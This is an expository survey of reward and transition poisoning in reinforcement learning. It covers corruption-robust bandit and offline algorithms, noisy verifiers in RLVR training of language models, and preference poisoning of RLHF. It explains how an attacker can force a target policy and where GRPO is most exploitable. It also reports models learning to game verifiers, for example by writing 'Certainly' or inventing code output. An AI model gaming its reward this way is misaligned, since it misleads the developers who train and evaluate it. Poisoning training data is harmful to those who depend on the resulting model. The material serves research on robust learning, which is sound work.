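A false reward in a bandit distorts the learner's estimate for one arm, or for arms with similar features. In a Markov decision process, where actions also affect the next state, a false reward can change decisions many steps before the one it follows. An adversary that can falsify the transitions between states can also influence which states the learner visits.

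### A depot, a bridge and a market

Suppose a delivery robot starts every day at a depot. It can make a local delivery, which earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the day, or drive to a bridge. From the bridge, it can take a road, which gets it to a market before closing time with probability 0.9, or a footpath, which does so with probability 0.1. A delivery at the market earns 0.8 on average. If the robot arrives late, it earns nothing.

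Each day is an episode, a run of at most H steps after which the learner starts again. The learner computes values backwards from the end of the episode:

value of an action = its immediate reward + the average value of the next state

The value of a state is the value of the best action there. The market is worth 0.8, so taking the road is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Driving to the bridge is therefore also worth 0.72, which is more than the 0.5 from a local delivery.

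| What the adversary does | Value of the market | Value of the bridge | Best choice at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.72 | bridge |
| Halves every reward at the market | 0.4 | 0.36 | local delivery |
| Blocks one in three successful road trips | 0.8 | 0.48 | local delivery |

When the adversary halves the market rewards, the robot makes the wrong choice at the depot even though all its records from the depot are true. When the adversary blocks road trips, every reward is true. After either attack, the robot no longer visits the bridge or the market, so it learns nothing more about any action in those two states. In a larger problem, blocking one road can keep the robot from learning about any of the states beyond it.

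False transitions can also misdirect exploration. To collect more data about the market, the robot uses its recorded transitions to plan a route there. If the adversary makes the first few trips along the footpath arrive on time, the robot may use the footpath for later trips, even though nine out of ten of those will fail.

### Making a chosen policy look best

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who wants the agent to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for every state. The attacker knows the true rewards and transitions. In this version of the problem there are no episodes, and the agent maximises its average reward per step. An attacker who changes only rewards has to solve the following problem:

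minimise the size of the change to the rewards, subject to

average reward of the target policy ≥ average reward of every other policy + m

where m is a safety margin. With 20 states and four actions, there are about 1.1 trillion policies to compare. But Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours, the 60 policies that differ from it in a single state. The transitions stay the same, so the share of time that each policy spends in each state does too, and every condition is linear in the rewards. This makes the problem a convex program, and it always has a solution.

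One successful attack leaves the rewards for the target's actions unchanged. For any other action in a state, it takes the neighbour that uses this action and lowers the action's reward by

(neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + m)/share of time the neighbour spends in that state

or by nothing if this is negative. Suppose the neighbour earns 0.1 more per step than the target and m is 0.05. If the neighbour spends a fifth of its time in the state, the attacker has to lower the reward by 0.75. If it spends only 2% of its time there, the reduction is 7.5, which a system with a limited reward range would reject.

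Rakhsha and colleagues also prove that the largest change the attacker has to make is at least α/2 times the largest of these reductions, where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two choices of state and action. If two choices always lead to different states, α is 0 and this lower bound gives no information.

Poisoning only the transitions is harder, because it also changes how much time each policy spends in each state. Sometimes no change to the transitions can make the target policy best, such as when its action gives a reward of 0 in every state and another action always gives 1.

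The attacker falsifies feedback one step at a time when the agent is still learning. If the attacker leaves feedback on the target's actions unchanged and the agent has sublinear regret, the attacker needs to intervene in only a vanishing share of steps, as in the bandit attacks.

### Which problems resist cheap poisoning

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, determine when such an attack can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d features φ(s, a) of the state s and action a. The attacker looks for false reward weights θ† for each step that make the margin m as large as possible, under three conditions:

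1. **The target looks best.** In every state s that the target policy can reach, Q†(s, target action) ≥ Q†(s, a) + m for every other action a. Here Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards if the learner follows the target policy afterwards.
2. **Following the target costs the attacker nothing.** In the same states, φ(s, target action)·θ† = φ(s, target action)·θ, where θ stands for the true weights.
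3. **The false weights stay within the normal range.** The length of θ† is at most √d.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attacker can, at sublinear cost, impose the target policy on every learner with sublinear regret if and only if the largest possible m is positive. For one-step episodes, this is the condition Wang, Xu and Wang found for linear bandits.

In longer episodes, true rewards later on the target policy's path can make an attack fail. Suppose the attacker wants the robot to drive to the bridge, take the footpath and deliver at the market. The market delivery is part of the target policy, so the attacker has to leave its reward at 0.8. The road is worth 0.72 and the footpath 0.08, so the attacker has to lower the reward for choosing the road by more than 0.64.

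The proof also works if the third condition is replaced by a direct limit on how much the attacker can change each reward. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker can't make the robot choose the footpath at sublinear cost. It can still promote the local delivery, because lowering the market's reward from 0.8 to 0.5 is enough to make the bridge look worse.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate it during roughly the first √T episodes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the total cost of such an attack is on the order of T^(3/4), under further conditions on the data and the type of learner.

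They tested the condition on three simulated control tasks. None of the tasks is linear, so they first trained a system to find features that make each one approximately linear. Training is partly random, so the same task came out vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust learned versions and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

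| Task | Attacker's target | Vulnerable: cost levels off | Vulnerable: target learned | Robust: cost doesn't level off | Robust: target not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | hold the pendulum sideways | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The condition predicted the outcome well, but the prediction applies to a set of learned features, not to the task itself, so someone who trains a Half-Cheetah robot can't conclude from these results that it is safe. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear environment.

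### Why the bandit defences need changes

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first sublinear regret guarantee for learners that face corrupted transitions as well as rewards and see only the results of their own actions. The paper assumes a weak adversary, which sees the learner's probabilities for each action before each episode and then decides whether to corrupt the episode. In a corrupted episode, it can replace all the rewards and transitions. The budget C is the number of corrupted episodes.

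Successive elimination fails here even without an adversary. Suppose an episode consists of 20 crossroads in a row, each with one right and one wrong turn, and a reward only at the end. A learner that tries all surviving actions equally often reaches the reward about once in a million episodes, and until then it has no basis for eliminating any turn. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of plain elimination can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

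Their algorithm, SUPERVISED.C, combines the multi-layer race with the exploration bonuses of UCB:

1. It runs about log T layers, and layer l keeps the data from at most about one episode in 2^l.
2. Each layer computes values backwards with the bonuses included, which draws the learner towards distant states it has rarely visited.
3. In every state, each layer passes a list of actions that could still be optimal to the next faster layer, which has to choose from this list.
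4. At every step of an episode, the learner may switch to a slower layer, with a probability on the order of 1/H. It never switches back within the episode.

The last rule solves a problem that bandits don't have. A misled fast layer may keep visiting states that a slower layer would avoid, so the slower layer would have no data from those states to correct it. Switching layers in the middle of an episode lets the slower layer collect that data.

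With S states and A actions, the regret over T steps is on the order of

C√(SAT) + S²AC + SAC²

ignoring logarithms and powers of H. Corruption therefore multiplies the main term, as it does in the race for bandits. Chen, Du and Jamieson removed this multiplication in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with regret on the order of √T + C². Their method estimates the value of every policy in a given set, and Lykouris and colleagues describe it as computationally inefficient.

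### Choosing among copies that assume different budgets

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the corruption term to C without requiring the learner to know C. Their method, COBE, also uses the race's idea of giving slower copies less data, but it compares how much whole copies earn instead of passing lists of actions between them:

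1. Each copy runs an algorithm that needs a corruption budget, and assumes a different one. The smallest is on the order of √T, and each of the others is twice the one before.
2. In each episode, COBE picks a copy at random. The copy with the smallest budget gets about half the episodes, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on.
3. If a copy earns clearly less per episode than one with a larger budget, COBE concludes that the smallest budget is too low. It drops that copy and restarts the others.

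Suppose the smallest budget is 1,024. The copy designed for 2,048 units of corruption runs in a quarter of the episodes, and the copy designed for 4,096 runs in an eighth, so each should receive at most about 512 units. All the copies can therefore use similar safety margins, and those designed for more corruption lose little performance by being more cautious.

COBE's regret is on the order of √T + C, which matches a known lower bound. If there is a single best policy and every episode starts in the same state, an extended version achieves min(1/Δ, √T) + C, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. Both results assume a weak adversary.

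For linear Markov decision processes, Wei and colleagues achieve the same √T + C regret, but only with an algorithm too slow to run in practice. They show that standard methods can have regret on the order of √(CT) even if the adversary corrupts only C episodes.

### Weighting records by their uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends confidence weighting from linear bandits to reinforcement learning and keeps its protection against a strong adversary. The algorithm works backwards through the steps of an episode. For each step, it fits a function to past records, using the state and action to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Records from rarely visited states or rarely chosen actions get less weight, so a false reward or transition can't move the estimate far,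 which limits the error passed to earlier steps.

The function can be non-linear, such as a neural network. To measure the uncertainty of a new record, the algorithm looks for functions that nearly agree on all earlier records and checks how much they can disagree on the new one.

If the learner knows C, its regret again grows like √T + C. For linear Markov decision processes it is on the order of

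√(H²d³T) + HdC

where each episode's total reward is at most 1. With ten features, ten steps and a million episodes, the first term is about 316,000, and a C of 100 adds only 10,000. If C is unknown, the learner can assume a budget of √T, but its regret may be linear if the true budget is larger.

The next table compares the four methods' bounds over a million episodes, ignoring everything except T and C. A dash means the bound exceeds a million. Lykouris et al. measure corruption by counting corrupted episodes, while Wei et al. and Ye et al. measure how far it can shift the reward plus the value of the next state.

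| Method | Adversary | Is C known? | Order of regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | weak | no | C√T + C² | 110,000 | – |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | weak | no | √T + C² | 11,000 | – |
| COBE | weak | no | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Uncertainty weighting | strong | yes | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The uncertainty-weighting algorithm estimates values without first estimating the transition probabilities. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) applies similar weights to a learner that estimates these probabilities and plans with them. This learner's regret is also on the order of √T + C.

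### When only the rewards are false

Corrupted transitions are much harder to handle than corrupted rewards. Wei and colleagues cite a proof that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret if the transitions may change arbitrarily in every episode. If the transitions stay fixed, a learner can handle arbitrary rewards with almost no extra regret, and the randomised methods designed for adversarial rewards work again.

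*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to losses that can occasionally be extremely large. Its algorithm applies follow-the-regularised-leader to the probabilities of visiting each state and taking each action there, and it skips losses above a threshold. If the losses have finite variance, its regret is on the order of √T for arbitrary losses. For losses from fixed distributions, the regret is on the order of log T if the learner knows the transitions and log² T if it doesn't. The self-bounding argument used for Tsallis-INF also covers limited corruption of the losses.

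### Learning from a fixed log

Hospitals and makers of driverless cars often can't let a learner experiment, so it has to learn from records of what doctors or drivers did. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study this setting. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The adversary sees all the records and replaces a fraction η of them.

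They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a policy whose expected reward per episode is within less than the order of

dHη

of the best policy's. The proof uses a problem in which every pair of state and action has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs:

1. At least one pair makes up no more than 1/d of the log. The adversary uses all its false records on this pair.
2. It can then shift the pair's average reward by dη.
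3. Suppose another pair's reward lies halfway between the rarest pair's true and false averages. The learner can't tell whether the rarest pair is really better or only looks better.
4. Whichever it chooses, it loses dη/2 per step in one of the two cases, or dHη/2 over an episode.

With 20 pairs and 1% false records, the adversary can falsify a fifth of the rarest pair's records and shift its average by 0.2. With 100 pairs, it can falsify all of the rarest pair's records. Designing the log carefully doesn't help, because even a perfectly balanced log gives each pair only 1/d of the records.

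In supervised learning, Kearns and Li's limits on the error depend on the corruption rate η but not on the number of features. A spam filter's error is an average over all emails, so an adversary that makes it misclassify one rare kind of email does little harm. But in reinforcement learning, if an adversary falsifies the data about one action, the policy may choose that action in every episode.

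### Thin coverage and the learner's own choices

False data can do harm by exploiting thin coverage or by reducing the coverage itself. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues involves only the first, because the learner never chooses which data to collect. The factor d therefore comes entirely from spreading the records over many pairs. In the earlier log with two advertisements and 190 false records in a million, dη is 2 × 0.00019 = 0.00038, which is exactly the largest gap those records could reverse. Successive elimination lost 0.1 per page view to the same number of false rewards because they also made it stop collecting data on the better advertisement.

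Zhang and colleagues contrast the factor d with the best lower bound they knew for online learning, which was on the order of Hη. For strong adversaries, the contrast is smaller than it seemed, because Wang and colleagues' later bound of KC for bandits amounts to Kη per round when the adversary corrupts a fraction η of the rounds.

Choosing actions can also protect a learner. Suppose a log has 10% of its records from arm 1, with an average reward of 0.75, and 90% from arm 2, with an average of 0.5. If the log is clean, arm 1 is better. But arm 1's true average may be 0.25, and the adversary may have changed half of its records from 0 to 1, which corrupts 5% of the log. The learner can't distinguish these cases from the log, so if it does well on clean logs, it must choose arm 1 in both and lose 0.25 per round in the second.

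An online learner could pull both arms equally often. The same 5% of false records could then shift arm 1's average by at most 0.1, too little to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that a learner using a log with poor coverage can't do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it is told whether the data are corrupted.

If the log covers every direction in feature space, the learner doesn't need to know η. Zhang and colleagues replace the regression at each step with one that tolerates false records, and prove a loss bound on the order of H³η/ξ when the log is large, where ξ measures how well the log covers its rarest direction. When ξ takes its best possible value, about 1/d, this bound matches the lower bound except for the power of H.

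When the log covers only the actions of one good policy, the learner has to be pessimistic and subtract a penalty from the estimated values of actions with little data. The penalty depends on η, and the loss grows like √η instead of η.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) improves on this by giving uncertain records less weight. With total corruption C over n episodes, the extra loss in a linear problem is on the order of dC/n, compared with d√(C/n) for the earlier method. For d = 10 features and a C of 1% of n, that is 0.1 instead of 1, ignoring H and constants. The learner still has to know C. The adversary also differs in that it acts during data collection, so one false transition changes the rest of that episode.

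An online learner can set each record's weight when the record arrives, but in a fixed log each weight depends on all the others. Ye and colleagues start with equal weights and recompute them until none changes by more than a factor of two. In their experiments with corrupted data, the practical version of their method improved on the previous best uncertainty-based method by 104%.

### When only a few features matter

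A guarantee that grows with the number of features, d, is useless if the log has more features than episodes. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner doesn't know which. The lower bound of dHη doesn't apply because its proof requires every feature to matter.

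If the log covers one good policy, they prove that for a large enough log the loss is on the order of

H³√(κsη)

where κ measures how much more often the good policy relies on some combination of features than the log does. With 10,000 features of which five matter, 1% false data and κ = 2, the square root is about 0.3. Replacing s with d would make it about 14.

The usual form of pessimism, which sets a penalty for each state and action, doesn't work here. Each penalty has to allow for the worst possible set of relevant features. That set can differ between states and actions, although only one set can be right, so the penalties become far too large. Tran and colleagues use an actor-critic method instead. The actor proposes a policy, and the critic finds the lowest value that policy could have at the start of the episode, given the data. Because the policy is fixed, the critic doesn't need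 a separate penalty for every state and action.

The regression behind this guarantee is too slow for large problems. A faster regression replaces √η with η^(1/4) in the guarantee, which raises the 0.3 in the example to 1.0. Even then, the critic has to search for a small set of relevant features, and Tran and colleagues know of no fast way to do this without further assumptions about the data.

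## False rewards in the training of language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, because a program called a verifier can score the answers. This is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier compares a final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on a set of tests.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed, across 58 studies, the mistakes that verifiers make. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

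### One prompt, one answer, one score

In bandit terms, the prompt is the context, the complete answer is the arm and the score is the reward. The model gets no information about what other answers would have scored. *RAPID* (2025) describes this setup as a single-step Markov decision process, which makes it a contextual bandit. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), machine translation researchers took the same view before large language models, treating a whole translated sentence as one action.

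If each possible answer is an arm, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ arms for answers of 100 tokens. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a manageable number by grouping answers that follow the same line of reasoning and treating each group as one arm.

Unlike the earlier bandit learners, a language model starts with strong preferences from pretraining and has no exploration bonus, so it tries only what it already has some chance of writing. Rad and colleagues point out that if this chance is zero for every correct answer, training can't raise it. Each score also changes parameters that the model uses for all prompts, whereas the bandit learners keep a separate average for each arm.

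Prompts are usually repeated several times during training, so a mistake in the answer key produces a false score each time. *OLIVIA* (2026) notes that when a model works as an agent, the context at each step includes its earlier actions and their results. This is closer to the delivery robot's problem than to a bandit. *BRiTE* (2025) explains that even a single answer can be treated this way, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state.

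### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many of these models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier scores each one, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, equal to (its score − the group's average score)/the group's standard deviation.
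4. An update to the model makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit known as clipping restrains large changes, and some versions add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose that two of eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The next table shows what happens when the verifier scores one answer wrongly.

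| Answer | No error | One wrong answer accepted | One correct answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the right score | 1.73 | 1.29 | 2.65 |
| The answer with the false score | – | 1.29 instead of −0.58 | −0.38 instead of 1.73 |
| Wrong answers with the right score | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

One false score therefore changes all eight advantages. In UCB, a false reward changes only the average of the arm that the learner pulled.

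The effect is largest when all eight answers are wrong. With true scores, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the only positive advantage in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare success, much as Exp3 gives extra weight to a rare pull. A strong adversary with a limited number of false scores could exploit this by saving them for the hardest prompts.

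### Two studies of noisy rewards

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang challenged the idea that models can learn well from false labels. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly wrong answer keys, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5% of that of a model trained on correct keys.

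Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys gave the correct answer in a different form. Using GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on these problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. It did about as well as a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box.

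The wrong answer keys came from mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made, so the model could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. Using random numbers as keys did more damage, leaving the model's accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training.

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

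A month later, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) published *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, they reversed all test results for a group of 16 answers with a fixed probability, and made a new random choice each time a prompt recurred.

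Without noise, the best score in each run averaged 90.0%, up from 48.7% before training. The average was 89.4% with 10% noise, 89.6% with 20% and 88.0% with 30%, but fell to 81.7% with 40% and 59.9% with 50%. There were three to six runs at each noise level. In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, single runs with no noise, 5% noise and 30% noise each reached about 60%.

| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner and colleagues |
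|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3 8B |
| Task | mathematics | short Python programs |
| What is false | the answer key, in the same way each time | all scores in a group, chosen at random each time |
| Loss at 10% noise | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Loss at 50% noise | 3.1 to 7.3 points with five variants of GRPO | 30.1 points |
| Loss at 100% noise | 9.8 points | not tested |

The two papers' results disagree less than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.4, which includes the loss Zhu and Kang found. At 50% noise, the paper by Plesner and colleagues reports far more damage than Zhu and Kang's, despite having the more reassuring title.

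### Why the kind of noise matters

Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict to the difference between random flips and wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes. In the group with two correct answers, reversing all the scores changes the correct answers' advantage from 1.73 to −1.73. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, or 1.04. The average is still positive, so the model learns in the right direction, and the false updates tend to cancel out over many groups.

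A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time the problem returns, so its errors don't cancel out. But if half the keys are wrong, the problems with correct keys still give reliable information. When each reward is instead flipped at random with 50% probability, no problem gives reliable information, which explains why Plesner and colleagues' scores fell so sharply. The model still improved somewhat, probably because the noise never affected a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

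The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect a whole group of answers or single answers. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers 10% of the time, the best score fell to 86.4%. Reversing individual tests lowered it to 85.4%. These errors change the ranking of answers within a group. However, each figure comes from only two runs.

For random errors in single scores, Rad and colleagues give a simple rule based on

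J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Their analysis predicts that the model improves if J is positive, stops learning if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. The language model that Gupta and Joshi mention has a J of about 0.5 on MATH-500. Training with it as the verifier should take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier but reach the same accuracy. Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems confirmed that learning changes direction when J crosses zero.

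Real training runs have a limited number of steps, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. In Rad and colleagues' tests, final accuracy was 20.8% without noise. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were wrongly rejected answers and 14.6% when most were wrongly accepted ones. A penalty for moving away from the original model can also make the loss of accuracy permanent, because training then settles at a different balance between the penalty and the weaker reward signal.

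Tolerance for noise varies between models too. Gupta and Joshi report that when another team reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some of these models may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases. Zhu and Kang also used competition problems published after the model's release, so their results don't depend on MATH-500 alone.

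### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's errors may also depend on what the model writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with this word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. Its accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. Once every answer in a group contains the word, all the scores are 1 and all the advantages are zero, so the model has nothing left to learn from.

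When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model started writing Python-like code and making up the code's output, because the word tended to appear with this behaviour.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training does not reliably predict such problems. If few answers contain the rewarded word at first, few scores are false, but each false score makes the word more common. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the true sum. When it accepted them on only one side of the true sum, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was lower.

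Wrongly rejected answers did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps largely prevented the early halt in learning, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

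Plesner and colleagues saw something similar with language models as verifiers. Qwen3 8B reached 87.1% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. The researchers ran each test only once and couldn't tell which of the verifier's errors caused the decline.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They add independent audits of some answers and use the results to correct the updates. In their experiments with contextual bandits and a language model, this led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

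| Kind of error | What determines which scores are false | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | chance | reversed scores in Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues |
| Systematic error | the prompt or the answer | wrong keys in Zhu and Kang, rewarded words in Egashira and colleagues |
| Deliberate corruption | an adversary with a goal | none of these |

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, but they fixed the rule for those errors before training. None of these experiments includes an adversary that watches the model learn and chooses which scores to falsify, so good results under random noise don't show that GRPO can withstand an attack.

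### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, a formula can remove their average effect. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, a method first released in 2025, replace each score with

(score − a)/(1 − a − b)

where a is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and b is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.3, a score of 1 becomes 1.6 and a score of 0 becomes −0.4. A correct answer then gets 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

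The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of the true scores' standard deviation.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 2 in this example. This gives the rewards more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, but it doesn't distinguish false scores from true ones.

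To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the problems, left half of their correct solutions unchanged and put mistakes into the other half. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the random error rates from the example, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%; accuracy without noise was 74.3%. With a real reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains on programming problems were at most 1.5 percentage points.

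The method assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption because it always rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction by Cai and colleagues on data in which 50% of the answer keys were wrong. It did not consistently improve results, even when given the true error rates.

### Corrupted human preferences

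To train language models for qualities such as helpfulness, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. Learning from these preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The corresponding bandit problem is the dueling bandit, in which the learner chooses two arms in each round and sees only which one wins.

A common model sets the probability that the first answer wins at

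1/(1 + exp(second answer's reward − first answer's reward))

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. In 100 comparisons, an adversary would have to reverse about 24 results to make the other answer look better. Unlike a false reward, a false comparison can't be arbitrarily large, but it takes a win from one answer and gives it to the other.

If the learner uses its estimates to choose the next pair, false results can make it stop testing a good arm, as in an ordinary bandit. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training, so the data resemble a fixed log.

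Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for this case. An attacker sees the whole data set and can change a fraction η of the comparisons, including the recorded behaviour as well as people's choices. For data that cover every direction in feature space, their method works like this:

1. It filters out suspicious feature values.
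2. It estimates the rewards from the comparisons that fit best and leaves out a fraction η. With 10,000 comparisons and an η of 1%, it drops the 100 that its current estimate makes least likely, fits the rewards again, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
3. It passes the estimated rewards to an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning that tolerates false records.

The loss compared with the best policy then grows almost in proportion to η. If the data cover only what a good policy needs, the method also requires pessimistic estimates of the rewards, and the loss grows like √η or η^(1/4), depending on how the paper measures coverage. For an η of 1%, these factors are 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by powers of the number of features and steps. The proofs assume a linear Markov decision process, which is a strong simplification for a language model.

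*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who can only reverse existing choices. The victim uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without first estimating rewards. For a simplified class of models, reversing one choice shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Because each shift is limited in size, the paper proves a lower bound on the number of reversals needed to reach any target policy, and shows that in some cases no attack within a given number of reversals will work.

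The minimum grows with how strongly the honest comparisons pull the model away from the target. This pull normally increases with the size of the data set, since the training objective sums over all comparisons. The paper also cites an earlier result that an attacker must add false comparisons in proportion to the size of the original data set, unlike an attacker who plants a backdoor in pretraining.
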